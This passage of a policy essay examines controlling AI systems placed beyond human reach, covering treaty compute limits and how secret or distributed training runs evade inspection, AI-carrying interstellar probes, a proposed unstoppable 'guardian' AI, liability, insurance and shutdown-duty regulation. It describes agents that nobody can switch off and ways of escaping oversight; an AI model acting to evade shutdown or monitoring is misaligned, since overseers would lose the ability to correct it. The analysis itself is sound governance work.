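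This is why the draft also restricts research. It would prohibit or supervise work on more efficient training and better AI chips, and officials could lower the compute limits immediately if a discovery made them too high. But the research ban is the hardest part of the plan to enforce. A few people with ordinary computers can develop a new method, and one discovery, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. A commenter on MIRI's post explaining the limits considers it possible that 10^20 FLOP would be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that many operations in little more than a day, and no inspectorate could prevent it. The agreement would therefore gain time, and the amount would depend on how well governments could hold back research.

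A developer could also make a run harder to find by spreading it over many small sites, none of which would stand out. The run would still be illegal, because the draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together over a network, wherever they are. Slow connections between sites make training less efficient, and the draft would restrict research on overcoming this. Purchase records and employees would still provide evidence, and the authorities would have to rely on them more than on electricity use or satellite images.

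Secret government programs are a harder problem, because the government that should be searching for the chips would be hiding them. Scher and colleagues answer that the United States and China would each use their own intelligence services, as they do for nuclear weapons. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a co-author compares this to the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow checked each other's arsenals. But a missile silo is easier to recognize than a server room, and the draft allows lighter inspection of sensitive military sites. Scher and colleagues concede that registering chips may not give enough assurance if a government undermines the search at home.

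A state could also break the agreement openly, since it would still have its chips. The draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal and the removal or destruction of large clusters, but North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. Threatening to bomb a data center is credible against a weak state, but much less so against one with nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues mention a possible alternative, in which the United States and China would install switches that let either permanently shut down the other's clusters. Each side would worry, though, that the other might use its switch in an unrelated dispute.

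Finally, the monitoring would be intrusive. Officials would examine training data, interview AI researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They also point out that the United States already stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

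That comparison is fair for large data centers, which are industrial sites with few owners. It is weaker for researchers, because a government that keeps lists of people and their jobs can use them against its critics. The argument about concentrated power will persuade mainly those who think superintelligence could arrive fairly soon. Governments could avoid much of the intrusion by monitoring only large clusters. But if the compute needed to train a given model kept falling threefold each year, they would have to lower the size threshold to a third of its previous level each year to catch the same models.

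## Probes sent beyond the solar system

If inspectors miss a secret training run, they may still find the computers later and switch them off. They would lose that chance if the developer sent the finished AI system to another star aboard a probe. Nobody can build such a probe today, but this is the most extreme case. Distance alone would prevent almost any control after launch, so people would have to decide beforehand what the probe may do.

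### Probes that copy themselves

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in general terms how a machine could build a copy of itself. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler brought the idea into the debate about why we see no sign of other civilizations. A self-replicating probe would fly to a star, mine the local asteroids, build copies of itself and send them to other stars. If every probe built two copies, the 37th generation would number about 137 billion, more than one for each star system in our galaxy. At a tenth of the speed of light, the copies would still need about a million years to cross the galaxy.

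Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, argues that the mining and building are much harder than enthusiasts assume. On Earth, methods of concentrating metal from rock rely on gravity, water or air, which asteroids lack. Furnaces need heat-resistant linings, which are made in other furnaces. A 1980 NASA study assumed that a replicating factory could make 90 to 96 percent of its own parts and import the rest from Earth, but the missing parts are the hardest to make, such as computer chips, sensors and precision bearings. The probe would also have to survive a trip that takes tens of thousands of years at the speed of today's spacecraft, and we have only about 50 years of experience with how long machines last in space.

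Readers replied that some asteroids are mostly metal, that others contain carbon compounds, and that a probe could spin to imitate gravity. So the raw materials exist, but Marinko is asking for a complete process that turns asteroid rock into finished machine parts without supplies from Earth. He accepts that such a process is physically possible, and a very capable AI might find one. His doubts are a good reason not to expect a self-copying probe soon. They matter less for a probe that does not copy itself, which could still carry an AI system beyond human reach.

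Energy limits who could send a fast probe. Accelerating a 100-ton factory, the size assumed in the NASA study, to a tenth of the speed of light would take about 4.5 × 10^19 joules even with a perfect engine, or roughly five months of the world's electricity production. A 500-kilogram probe would need about as much electricity as Switzerland uses in a year, and braking at the destination would take more. For now, only a very rich state could attempt this, and other governments would probably notice the preparations.

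### Why later control fails

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light-years away. An operator who sent a question to a probe there would wait at least 8.4 years for an answer, even if the probe still received and obeyed commands.

Suppose that people on Earth send a faster spacecraft to catch the probe instead. The probe travels at speed v, and the chaser leaves D years later at speed w. By then the probe is a distance vD ahead. The chaser gains w − v on it every year, so it catches up after

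vD / (w − v)

years. If the probe travels at 0.10c (a tenth of the speed of light) and the chaser leaves ten years later at 0.12c, the chase takes 50 years and ends six light-years from Earth. That is farther away than Proxima Centauri. If the probe had stopped there, it would have had three years at the star before the chaser arrived.

A chaser can reach a star at distance L before the probe does only if it leaves within L/v − L/w years. For a probe traveling to Proxima Centauri at 0.10c, the figures are:

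| Speed of pursuit | Time to catch a probe with a ten-year start | Distance from Earth at that point | Latest departure that still reaches the star first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12c | 50 years | 6 light-years | 7 years after the probe |
| 0.15c | 20 years | 3 light-years | 14 years |
| 0.20c | 10 years | 2 light-years | 21 years |
| Radio signal | 1.1 years | 1.1 light-years | 38 years |

The distances for spacecraft assume that the probe keeps flying. A chaser that caught up might not be able to do anything. At 0.12c it would pass the probe at 6,000 kilometers a second, so it would have to either slow to the probe's speed or hit a small, dark object on the way past. If the probe had already sent out copies, a separate chaser would have to pursue each one.

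Slow probes are much easier to catch. Voyager 1 travels at about 17 kilometers a second and would take some 74,000 years to travel as far as Proxima Centauri. A chaser twice as fast could leave ten years after a probe that slow and catch it within another ten. A probe in deep space is therefore beyond reach only if it is too fast for anyone to catch or if nobody is willing to try.

The Outer Space Treaty also applies in interstellar space, but it would be hard to enforce there. In *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, Haqq-Misra (2023) finds it unclear how a government could keep supervising such a long mission, especially if the company running it had technology the government lacked.

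### A guardian AI on every probe

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent guardian. The guardian would enforce a short universal code in any colony the probe founded. The term "nightwatchman" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and their property and does little else.

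The space governance supplement to *AI 2040* (2026) mentions the idea in passing. *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets out how it thinks governments should handle AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group kept space out of the main text because it feared talk of auctioning galaxies would put off officials in Washington. The supplement suggests the guardian as one way to protect property, by stopping a colony from sending out probes to seize resources that belong to others. Forethought would also have the guardian prevent anyone from destroying the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale.

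Forethought's argument for local enforcement begins with the time messages take to travel between stars. Forethought cites an observation that historical empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took from England to Australia in the 19th century. A message to Proxima Centauri takes about 17 times as long. If a civilization in one galaxy attacked another galaxy, civilizations in neighboring galaxies might not hear of it for millions of years, and they would have little reason to spend resources on punishing the attacker.

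A star system may be easier to defend than to conquer, in which case most colonies could live safely next to bad neighbors. But the same advantage would keep outsiders from stopping a colony that tortured its own inhabitants. A colony could also waste whole stars in a race to claim territory. And it might trigger vacuum decay, a speculative process in which empty space drops to a lower energy state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path.

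Forethought thinks that with so many colonies, it is statistically inevitable that some will do one of these things. The arithmetic is the same as for the unilateralist's curse. If each of a million colonies independently has a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, the probability that at least one does is about 63 percent. This reasoning applies to torture or a race for territory, which are clearly possible, but if physics rules out vacuum decay, no number of reckless colonies could cause it. Forethought cites an estimate of about a 25 percent chance that anyone could ever trigger vacuum decay deliberately.

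### What the guardian could do

The guardian would need enough power to win any conflict within its colony. Forethought proposes that it should:

- watch the growth of industry, and make sure that any new superintelligence in the colony either shares its aims or cannot interfere with it
- stop anyone from breaking the code, which probably means auditing what the colony's computers are doing
- let a probe leave only if it carries a copy of the guardian and obeys rules against wasteful racing
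- enforce contracts between people in different star systems, if they ask for this
- possibly collect taxes for shared projects such as scientific research

The rule about copies makes the plan work over long distances. Earth would have to check only the probes that leave the solar system. Each guardian would then check the next departures, so every later colony would start with a guardian. Forethought would exempt probes that are very slow or cannot replicate, unless they carry technology advanced enough to endanger everyone. It admits that nobody knows where to draw this line.

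A guardian able to defeat a whole colony would presumably need weapons or the means to make them, which may conflict with existing law. According to Haqq-Misra, a strict reading of the Outer Space Treaty would bar interstellar missions from carrying any weapons.

Guardians would accept changes to the code from "legitimate authorities". For example, they would all adopt a new prohibition if everyone voted for it, and if someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe, they would all learn to watch for it. But changing the code would be very slow. A colony 1,000 light-years away would hear of a proposed change after 1,000 years, its votes would take another 1,000 to come back, and the result would arrive 1,000 years after that. Eventually the expansion of the universe would carry distant colonies out of range of any message.

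The guardians would also have to tell a genuine update from a forged one. They could require a secret digital key, but anyone who stole it could rewrite the law for every colony within range. Splitting the key among many holders would make it harder to steal but would slow updates further.

Forethought accepts that its plan might delay departures. People would need time to agree on the code, and it may be wise to wait until science is nearly complete, so that the guardians know what to guard against. Most updates would then be unnecessary. Sending the guardians after the probes would be imprudent, because a colony might outrun or overpower a guardian that arrived late. In the example above, a guardian traveling at 0.12c would have to leave within seven years of the probe to reach the star first.

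### Lock-in, shared flaws and surveillance

Forethought calls its proposal a "lock-in event", meaning it could fix one set of rules for a very long time. If the code were too broad or too hard to change, it could prevent moral progress, since most past societies would have written rules that we now consider terrible. If it were too narrow, people would find ways around it, and if it were too easy to change, someone could alter it for bad purposes. Parrack, whom Forethought credits with an earlier version of the idea, long opposed strong space governance for fear of lock-in and tyranny, but now favors locking in definitions of "catastrophe" and "tyranny" only softly, so that people could still amend them.

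The rule about property may cause the most trouble, because a guardian that protects property also protects whatever division of space people made at the start. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the AI Futures Project would let people sell their shares of space, so that whoever was rich when AI arrived could own much of the universe permanently. The post proposes banning such sales, or handing out only the resources within 1,000 light-years now and leaving the rest to later decisions. A guardian could enforce either arrangement, but people would have to choose one before the first probe left.

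Forethought also worries that identical guardians would share any flaw. It suggests using several designs, but concedes that this raises the chance that at least one is faulty. If each design independently has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, using a single design means a 1 percent chance that every colony has a flawed guardian. With ten designs, that chance is almost zero, but the chance that some colonies have a flawed guardian rises to nearly 10 percent. Several designs are clearly better if a flaw harms only the colony where it occurs, but a single design is safer if one unguarded colony could destroy all the others. The choice therefore depends largely on whether something like vacuum decay is possible.

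The guardian would need extensive surveillance to detect superweapons, unauthorized spacecraft and plots to disable it. Forethought hopes that watching large industrial sites would be enough, and that guardians would otherwise leave people alone. That may be enough to detect spacecraft, but it is less likely to be enough to detect suffering. If a colony ran conscious minds on its computers, a building full of happy minds would look much like a building full of miserable ones. The guardian would have to inspect the minds themselves, which is much more intrusive than watching industrial sites.

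Forethought thinks no current government should have such powers, since a system designed to find terrorists can also find dissidents. It hopes for inspection methods that reveal only whether someone is breaking the code. It also suggests the guardians could switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. This would limit surveillance to a small part of history, but Forethought admits nothing would then prevent a colony from causing suffering.

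### The guardian is also beyond reach

The proposal would put many superintelligent AI systems where nobody could stop them in time. The colonists could not switch off their guardian, because its job includes preventing that. People on Earth could send it new rules, but these would take years or millennia to arrive, and a guardian that had gone wrong might ignore them.

Defenders could reply that the guardian adds no new danger to a probe that an AI system already runs. Without a guardian, each colony would depend on whatever system its founders had chosen, and nobody elsewhere could stop that system either. This is reasonable if the other system is equally powerful. But a guardian must by design be stronger than everything around it, so the colonists would have no protection if it failed. They might have some protection against an ordinary AI system, because people and other systems in the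 colony could resist it.

The guardian would therefore have to be extraordinarily reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all colonies and the whole future, to be far below one. With a million colonies, keeping that number at 0.01 would require each guardian to have at most a one-in-100-million chance of ever failing. Engineers could not establish this by testing, which would require watching hundreds of millions of guardians for their entire lifetimes, so they would need a mathematical proof.

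Engineers can prove that some small programs meet their specifications, but they cannot do this for today's large AI models. A proof would also not help if the specification were wrong, and the specification would have to define "astronomical suffering" exactly. According to a comment on *AI 2040*, the supplement concedes that a superintelligence may need considerable thought to define torture and slavery precisely. In that case, people would have to trust one superintelligence to write the rules that another would enforce.

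Forethought says that it would probably oppose its own plan without these guarantees. They are far from being in place, so nobody could follow the plan now, and it is best read as a description of what a safe departure would require.

### Unrestricted departure, copy limits and a moratorium

The simplest alternative is to let anyone leave. Forethought quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who sees a "limitless possibility for escape from world politics" in space. Free departure would avoid surveillance and allow many kinds of society, and mistakes in one colony would not automatically recur in the others. Spreading people out would also protect them against a disaster on Earth. But those who left first could claim as much as they could hold, and nobody could help the people or minds that a cruel colony created.

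Spreading out would not protect anyone from a danger that travels at the speed of light. If a colony ship traveling at 0.9c had a 1,000-year start on vacuum decay, the pursuit formula, with w equal to c, shows that the decay would overtake it after another 9,000 years. Only the expansion of the universe could put people permanently out of its range. A commenter on another forum post, *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, estimates that this would take about 20 billion years.

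Designers could instead limit how often a probe copies itself. If every probe made two copies until the tenth generation, which made none, there would be 2,047 probes, including the original. A counter in the software could enforce the limit. But if each new copy had a one-in-10,000 chance of losing the counter, the probability that at least one did would be about 18 percent. That probe's descendants could multiply without limit and would soon outnumber the rest.

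A physical limit on copying would be harder to lose. Marinko objects that a probe cannot make its own chips, but this could be a safety feature, since a probe that left with enough chips for 100 copies could make no more than 100. The limit would work until the AI system on board learned to make chips, so it suits a simple probe better than a superintelligent one. Neither limit controls what a single probe does when it arrives.

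A moratorium would temporarily ban all departures. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* calls for a ban until people have dealt with the risks that could spread across a galaxy and worked out how to govern one. Forethought's plan also begins with a wait, and differs mainly in giving more detail about what should end it. A moratorium is the only one of these options that people could later reverse. For now it sacrifices almost nothing, since nobody is able to leave and the nearest stars will still be there in 1,000 years.

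A ban on leaving the solar system would become harder to enforce as more people acquired the means to leave, because a single fast probe would be enough to break it. Governments would also have to monitor activity within the solar system. *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority by seizing unclaimed resources there. That country or company might then ignore the ban.

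People could use the waiting time to practice. A commenter on the forum version of *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes increasing everyone's resources tenfold, seeing what goes wrong, and repeating this several times before anyone leaves. Signals cross the solar system in hours, so other people could still step in if an experiment failed. The experiments would also be a useful, if imperfect, test of the guardians.

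## Arguments for and against regulation

A ban on leaving the solar system would cost almost nothing today because nobody can leave. Rules about satellites and AI agents would restrict people who already have projects under way, so they need a stronger defense. The case for prior control rests on four premises:

1. Some deployments beyond reach could gravely harm people who never agreed to them.
2. Once a system is beyond reach, later remedies fail.
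3. Actors who decide alone will sometimes misjudge the risk.
4. Governments can apply prior control at an acceptable cost.

If these claims are true, and if governments should prevent grave harm when the drawbacks of doing so are acceptable, then governments should impose some control on such deployments before they happen. The argument doesn't establish which kind of control. It also applies only to systems that nobody could stop in time, so a person can accept it and still oppose licenses for ordinary chatbots.

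### Could the harm be grave?

A system beyond human reach can do grave harm only if it has a dangerous ability and some way to affect people, such as an internet connection. A probe that carried a chatbot and an encyclopedia past Neptune would be very hard to stop, but it would hurt nobody. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that anyone who claims concentrated AI power will end in catastrophe should explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail.

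*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5 percent, and one in ten put it at 25 percent or more. These estimates are for AI in general, so they are weak evidence of how much danger comes from systems beyond human reach.

A skeptic can answer that present systems are too weak to matter. Agents without owners have relied on donations and speculation for money, and none is known to have done enough damage to support the argument for regulation. Lawmakers who act now may also regulate the wrong thing, much as a law on aircraft passed in 1900 would have dealt mainly with balloons.

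Qu and colleagues disagree about the timing and call self-sustaining agents a near-term possibility. The break-in at Hugging Face supports their view of what agents can do, although those agents ran on OpenAI's own computers. An agent that is harmless on release can also become dangerous if it replaces its model with a stronger open-weight one. Lawmakers often wait for a first accident and then fix its cause, but they could not fix a cause that was already beyond reach.

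The skeptic's objection is still a reason to exempt weak systems by applying the rules only above a certain level of ability. Regulators would have to measure what a system can do, because, as Friedman warns, a threshold based on a model's size would soon miss smaller models with dangerous abilities.

### Why paying afterward deters too little

Suppose that a firm with $1 billion in assets plans a deployment that has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is

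0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

A court cannot take more than the firm has, so the firm expects to pay only

0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million.

The firm would go ahead for an expected profit of $50 million, although the expected loss to everyone else would be almost $10 billion. It would also refuse to buy a $20 million safeguard that removed the danger completely, because the safeguard would save it only $10 million.

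Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Its share of the risk is its assets divided by the harm, or one thousandth in this case, however likely the harm is. Strict liability, under which victims need not prove carelessness, would make the firm easier to sue but would not give it more money to pay damages. An article in the magazine Noema argues for applying strict liability to advanced AI, as with blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals. It concedes that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy.

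A trillion dollars is a large but not absurd sum. Friedman mentions estimates that Hurricane Katrina cost $125 billion and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

Richer firms bear more of the risk. If the firm had $500 billion, it would expect to pay $5 billion, half of the expected harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, judged that the largest technology companies could pay $20 billion in damages but many AI startups could not. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, nevertheless doubts that inability to pay is the industry's main problem. He thinks Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He puts more weight on competition and overconfidence. If he is right, even a firm that could pay for the harm might take the risk.

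The calculation leaves out prison and disgrace, which deter some people who have little money to lose. Neither deters someone who expects to die before the harm occurs or is confident that nobody will trace the system to them.

Friedman would make the rest of the AI industry pay whatever a bankrupt firm cannot. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, which officials could estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue. In the example, the other companies would owe $999 billion, so they would have good reason to watch the firm. This could work among a few well-known companies, but it would do little about a wealthy individual or a small group, because the industry would not know whom to watch.

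Courts could also act on smaller accidents. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) describes a proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil to add punitive damages for the kinds of harm that tend to accompany much larger, uninsurable risks. A company would then pay heavily for a smaller accident while it still had the money. But this helps only if such an accident happens first, while the company can still change the system.

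### Insurance and bonds

A government could require the firm to buy insurance before deployment. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. At a 1 percent risk, they would expect to pay out $200 million and would charge at least that much. A $200 million premium would be 20 times the cost the firm faced without insurance, but still only 2 percent of the expected harm.

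Insurers are unlikely to offer anything close to $20 billion in AI coverage now. In *The coverage gap*, an executive at the insurance broker Aon says insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company. They worry more about a flaw in one widely used model leading to thousands of claims at once. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) reports that the largest AI companies cannot buy as much insurance as they want, and some have considered setting aside investors' money instead.

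Trout thinks little would change if the law required many companies to carry about $100 million of insurance but let insurers exclude catastrophes, because insurers would exclude them. He would require only the few most advanced developers to insure, for at least about $2 billion each, against named catastrophes that the policy could not exclude. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned, since that insurer would have little reason to be strict with it. Trout would prefer the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned jointly by its customers. If they did not, the government could make insurance companies cover them together.

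The history of nuclear power gives some support to this plan. Trout (2026) recounts in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers, with very little data, estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. That was roughly right, whereas a government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. The insurers also inspect the plants and charge more for badly run ones.

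Insurers can inspect a nuclear plant, demand repairs and use the threat of cancellation to force changes because the plant stays where it is and needs a new policy every year. They could do none of this with an AI system beyond reach, so they would have to collect the whole premium and impose all their conditions before launch. Compulsory insurance for such a system would therefore be a kind of prior control, with the insurer acting as the licensing office.

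Two kinds of bond could supplement insurance. Investors who buy a catastrophe bond earn high returns but lose money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests these bonds as a model for AI, because capital markets have far more money than insurers. It would be difficult to define the disaster so precisely that nobody could dispute whether it had happened. The other kind of bond is a deposit that an operator forfeits if it breaks a rule. A small firm could not deposit $1 trillion, but it might deposit $50 million and get it back after showing that it had shut its system down safely. The deposit would discourage neglect, but it would not come close to paying for a catastrophe.

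When no insurer will cover a risk, the government could insure it and charge a fee based on the danger. In the example, the fair fee would be $10 billion, ten times what the firm owns, so charging it would in effect forbid the project.

### Is existing law enough?

One argument against new regulation is that governments should first enforce the laws they have. Fraud, theft and hacking are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses, and governments can already order suppliers to stop serving an agent. Space law is stricter, since it makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. Von der Dunk explains in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law* that states must pay for damage on the ground without proof of fault, partly because victims might lack the technology to find out what went wrong. People harmed by AI often have the same problem.

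But most of these laws depend on someone who can still control the system. Von der Dunk notes that states can control uncrewed spacecraft most effectively by regulating the people on their own territory who operate them. A system beyond human reach has no such operator. He also leaves open whether terms such as "launching State" will still be adequate once AI makes the decisions in space. Neither sanctions nor a conviction stopped the Tornado Cash pools, which shows that laws have the same weakness on Earth.

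The agencies that might check a system beforehand also coordinate little. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, argues that this prevents American agencies from properly assessing space companies' claims, and she wants them to form a task force. Existing law may well be enough for an operator such as SpaceX, which plans to keep control of its satellites and has a great deal to lose, but it is not enough for someone who gives up control and has few assets.

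### Do lone actors misjudge?

Anyone who decides alone will sometimes be wrong, so a mistake becomes more likely as more people become able to act, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Trout adds that young organizations tend to neglect unlikely disasters. He also thinks the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Friedman quotes Musk, who said he had been slow to develop AI and humanoid robots until he realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not." If every developer reasons this way, no developer's caution has any effect.

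Officials make mistakes too. Von der Dunk questions whether governments still have the expertise to judge private space companies, which have hired many of the best people. Officials may also be too cautious, since the public blames them for approving projects that end in disaster but seldom for refusing useful ones.

A second opinion is still worth having. For example, if applicants overlooked a fatal flaw in 5 percent of projects and a reviewer missed 30 percent of those flaws, 1.5 percent of projects would go ahead with a fatal flaw instead of 5 percent. The benefit would be smaller if the reviewer relied on the applicant's own tests.

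### Can control work at an acceptable cost?

The cost of regulation depends mainly on how many projects a rule covers. Nearly every company wants to be able to stop its own software, so a rule about systems that nobody can stop would affect few companies. Requiring a license for every large training run or every satellite with an AI chip would cost much more.

If reviews and delays cost $100 million a year, they would be worth it if they reduced the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000. This standard is easy to meet, which should worry supporters of regulation, because people can justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough disaster. Regulators should therefore have to explain how the harm could plausibly happen.

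*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes a new body to oversee advanced AI, names four dangers in its plan. Rules could burden small developers too heavily, big companies could gain influence over the regulator, the state could abuse its powers, and projects could move abroad. The paper suggests a remedy for each, including lighter duties for less risky developers, a waiting period before officials may join the industry, and laws that expire unless lawmakers renew them. These ideas are sensible, but the paper contains no experiments to test how well they work.

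A more basic objection is that control cannot work. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thinks agents that nobody owns or can switch off are inevitable whatever governments do, because anyone can copy an open-weight model, developers in some country will always be careless, and a few people want to release such agents on purpose. He adds that a total ban would push even harmless agents into crime, as the war on drugs made the drug trade worse. He would rather give agents lasting identities, so that businesses could refuse to deal with the criminal ones, and strengthen defenses, perhaps with the help of more open models.

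Ball is probably right that some agents of this kind will appear, but their number and timing still matter. If each release independently had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, ten releases would carry a risk of about 10 percent, and 100 releases a risk of about 63 percent. Delay would also give defenders time to prepare. Some burglary is inevitable too, and people use both locks and laws against it. Ball's argument is also about software on the ground, whereas putting an AI system in space requires a rocket, which few can supply.

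His identity scheme would itself be a form of regulation, because cloud companies and banks would have to check an agent's identity before serving it. It would work well alongside prior control, since governments could try to keep the most dangerous agents from being released and use identities to limit what the others can do.

Regulation may also push projects to countries with looser rules. 80,000 Hours notes that Luxembourg introduced a law on space mining to attract foreign companies. The United Arab Emirates passed a law in 2023 that guarantees property rights in space resources even to companies that have only a subsidiary there. A small country could pass a similar law to attract AI projects, gaining jobs and fees while the whole world shared the risk.

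A government can respond by applying its rules to its own citizens and companies wherever they act. According to von der Dunk, lawyers generally accept that a state's responsibility for "national activities" in space already extends that far. A government can also refuse to export chips or rockets to countries without similar rules. Such measures should work fairly well against companies, which have offices, customers and supply chains to protect, but badly against a few people with a laptop and an open-weight model, who would not need to move.

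### Concentrated power

Whoever grants licenses decides who may use a powerful technology. Large companies can pay for lawyers and wait out delays, while small ones may give up. License holders may then persuade officials to keep the rules strict for newcomers. A government could also give licenses to its friends, or take over the most advanced work itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies, which it says could reduce the number of leading AI projects from perhaps four to one.

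*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI might let a single country, company or even person gain almost all the power in the world. People who fear this have good reason to distrust even an honest licensing office, because a later government will inherit it.

But leaving companies alone does not prevent concentration. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that companies could develop state-like intelligence and hacking abilities without any democratic checks, and that a small group could use advanced AI to carry out a coup. Tokos points out that SpaceX's main rivals in satellite internet already depend on SpaceX to launch their satellites. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can hold decision-makers to account and challenge their decisions.

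The objection is strongest against a license to develop AI and weaker against a duty to keep a working off switch, which any competent developer could meet. Even a license would be less dangerous if officials had to publish their criteria, decide by a deadline, explain refusals in writing and answer to a court. Insurance would raise the same problem, because Trout expects his plan to produce one insurer with a near monopoly, which would have much of the power of a licensing office.

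### Freedom from censorship and tyranny

One argument against regulation is that many governments cannot be trusted with the power to shut down every AI system. If dissidents use an AI agent to translate banned books and send them to readers, a government with that power will shut the agent down. It will do the same to a system that records war crimes or protects people's savings from confiscation. A system that nobody can stop is valuable to these users because their government cannot shut it down.

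But technology that makes it hard for a dictator to shut down an AI system also makes it hard for an honest court to do so. Hu and Rong accept that this kind of infrastructure can make a system more resilient, but argue that it also spreads responsibility among so many parties that nobody can be held to account. A dissident who launched an agent would also be unable to correct it if it began to produce false reports or if the secret police learned how to manipulate it.

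The systems that protect freedom seldom need dangerous abilities. An archive, an encrypted messaging service or a translation program can resist shutdown without being able to attack a power grid. A law could leave these alone and cover only systems that choose their own actions and could do grave harm. Some technology that is hard to alter could even make agents safer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests that decentralized tools could limit what agents do, much as legal contracts limit what people do. For example, a smart contract could set a daily spending cap that an agent could not change.

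The power to stop a dangerous AI system can be shared among people in several countries rather than held by one government. Suppose nine people in different countries each hold a key, and any five can stop the system together. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of giving in to improper pressure, the chance that five or more give in is less than one in 1,000. If each has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable in an emergency, the chance that too few are available is equally small. Collecting five keys takes time, however, so this arrangement suits slow dangers better than fast ones such as cyberattacks.

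### Should the same rule bind states?

The people at risk have no more say when a foreign government deploys a system than when a company does. Voters may have authorized their own government to take risks for them, but they cannot consent for people in other countries. States also have the most money and rockets. If a rule exempted states, a company could avoid it by finding a government sponsor. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty already makes a state responsible for activities in space whether a government agency or a private body carries them out.

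Governments would object that a military system has to survive enemy attempts to disable it, and that an off switch gives the enemy a target. They would also refuse to reveal secret satellites to foreign inspectors. These are good reasons not to give the switch to a rival or an international office, but they don't justify having no switch, because commanders also need to be able to stop a weapon that has gone wrong.

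The same basic rule should therefore apply to states, which would have to keep the power to override any dangerous system they deploy. Enforcement would have to differ, because a licensing office cannot keep fining its own country's army if the government objects. States would have to rely on treaties, their own intelligence services and the threat of retaliation in kind.

80,000 Hours suggests that arms control may be easier before anyone has built or tested the weapon. It also expects countries to be more willing to set aside self-interest on questions that matter only in the distant future. An agreement about probes to other stars might therefore be easier to reach than one about military satellites, although the satellites are more urgent.

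### Six policy designs

The main options differ in how much they ask of the person who wants to deploy a system:

| Design | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell an authority before deployment | Nobody has to act on the warning, and dishonest people stay silent |
| Licensing | Wait for permission | Officials may lack expertise, ask the wrong questions or favor big companies |
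| Staged approval | Pass a test before each step toward less control | The system may behave differently after the last step |
| Working shutdown | Keep a tested way to stop the system | The owner may refuse to use it, lose it or let thieves steal it |
| Insurance | Find an insurer willing to cover the harm | Cover is far too small for the worst disasters |
| Ban | Do not deploy | Secret deployments continue, and useful ones do not |

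Notification is the cheapest option and the easiest for states to accept. It would have revealed the tardigrades on Beresheet if Nova Spivack had complied. With 90 days' notice, other governments could at least ask questions or prepare their defenses. But if the authority cannot stop a deployment, people would only learn about a danger they cannot prevent.

Staged approval gives officials better evidence than a single decision would. A developer might first run its system on isolated computers while outside experts tried to make it misbehave, and then run it in low orbit with a working stop command. The developer could ask to give up some control only after both stages. But even long trials can miss rare faults. A fault that appears at random once every ten years on average has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a one-year trial.

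Requiring developers to keep a working way to shut down their systems is the most direct answer to the problem, because it prevents systems from going beyond reach. Officials can check compliance by watching the developer stop the system, which takes less expertise than predicting what an AI model will do. The requirement amounts to a ban for anyone who wants to build an agent that nobody can stop.

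It would therefore make sense to apply the shutdown duty to every system with dangerous abilities, and to let people apply for an exemption through staged approval. A weak research probe might get an exemption, but a system able to attack computers on its own should not. Insurance would help pay for smaller accidents in either case. Notification would be enough for systems that are hard to stop but cannot do much harm.

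All six designs work poorly against a small group that secretly runs an open-weight model on rented machines. The group would not notify anyone, apply for a license or buy insurance, and officials might learn of the agent only after it had caused damage. The model's developer, before publishing it, and the owners of the machines are best placed to prevent such harm.
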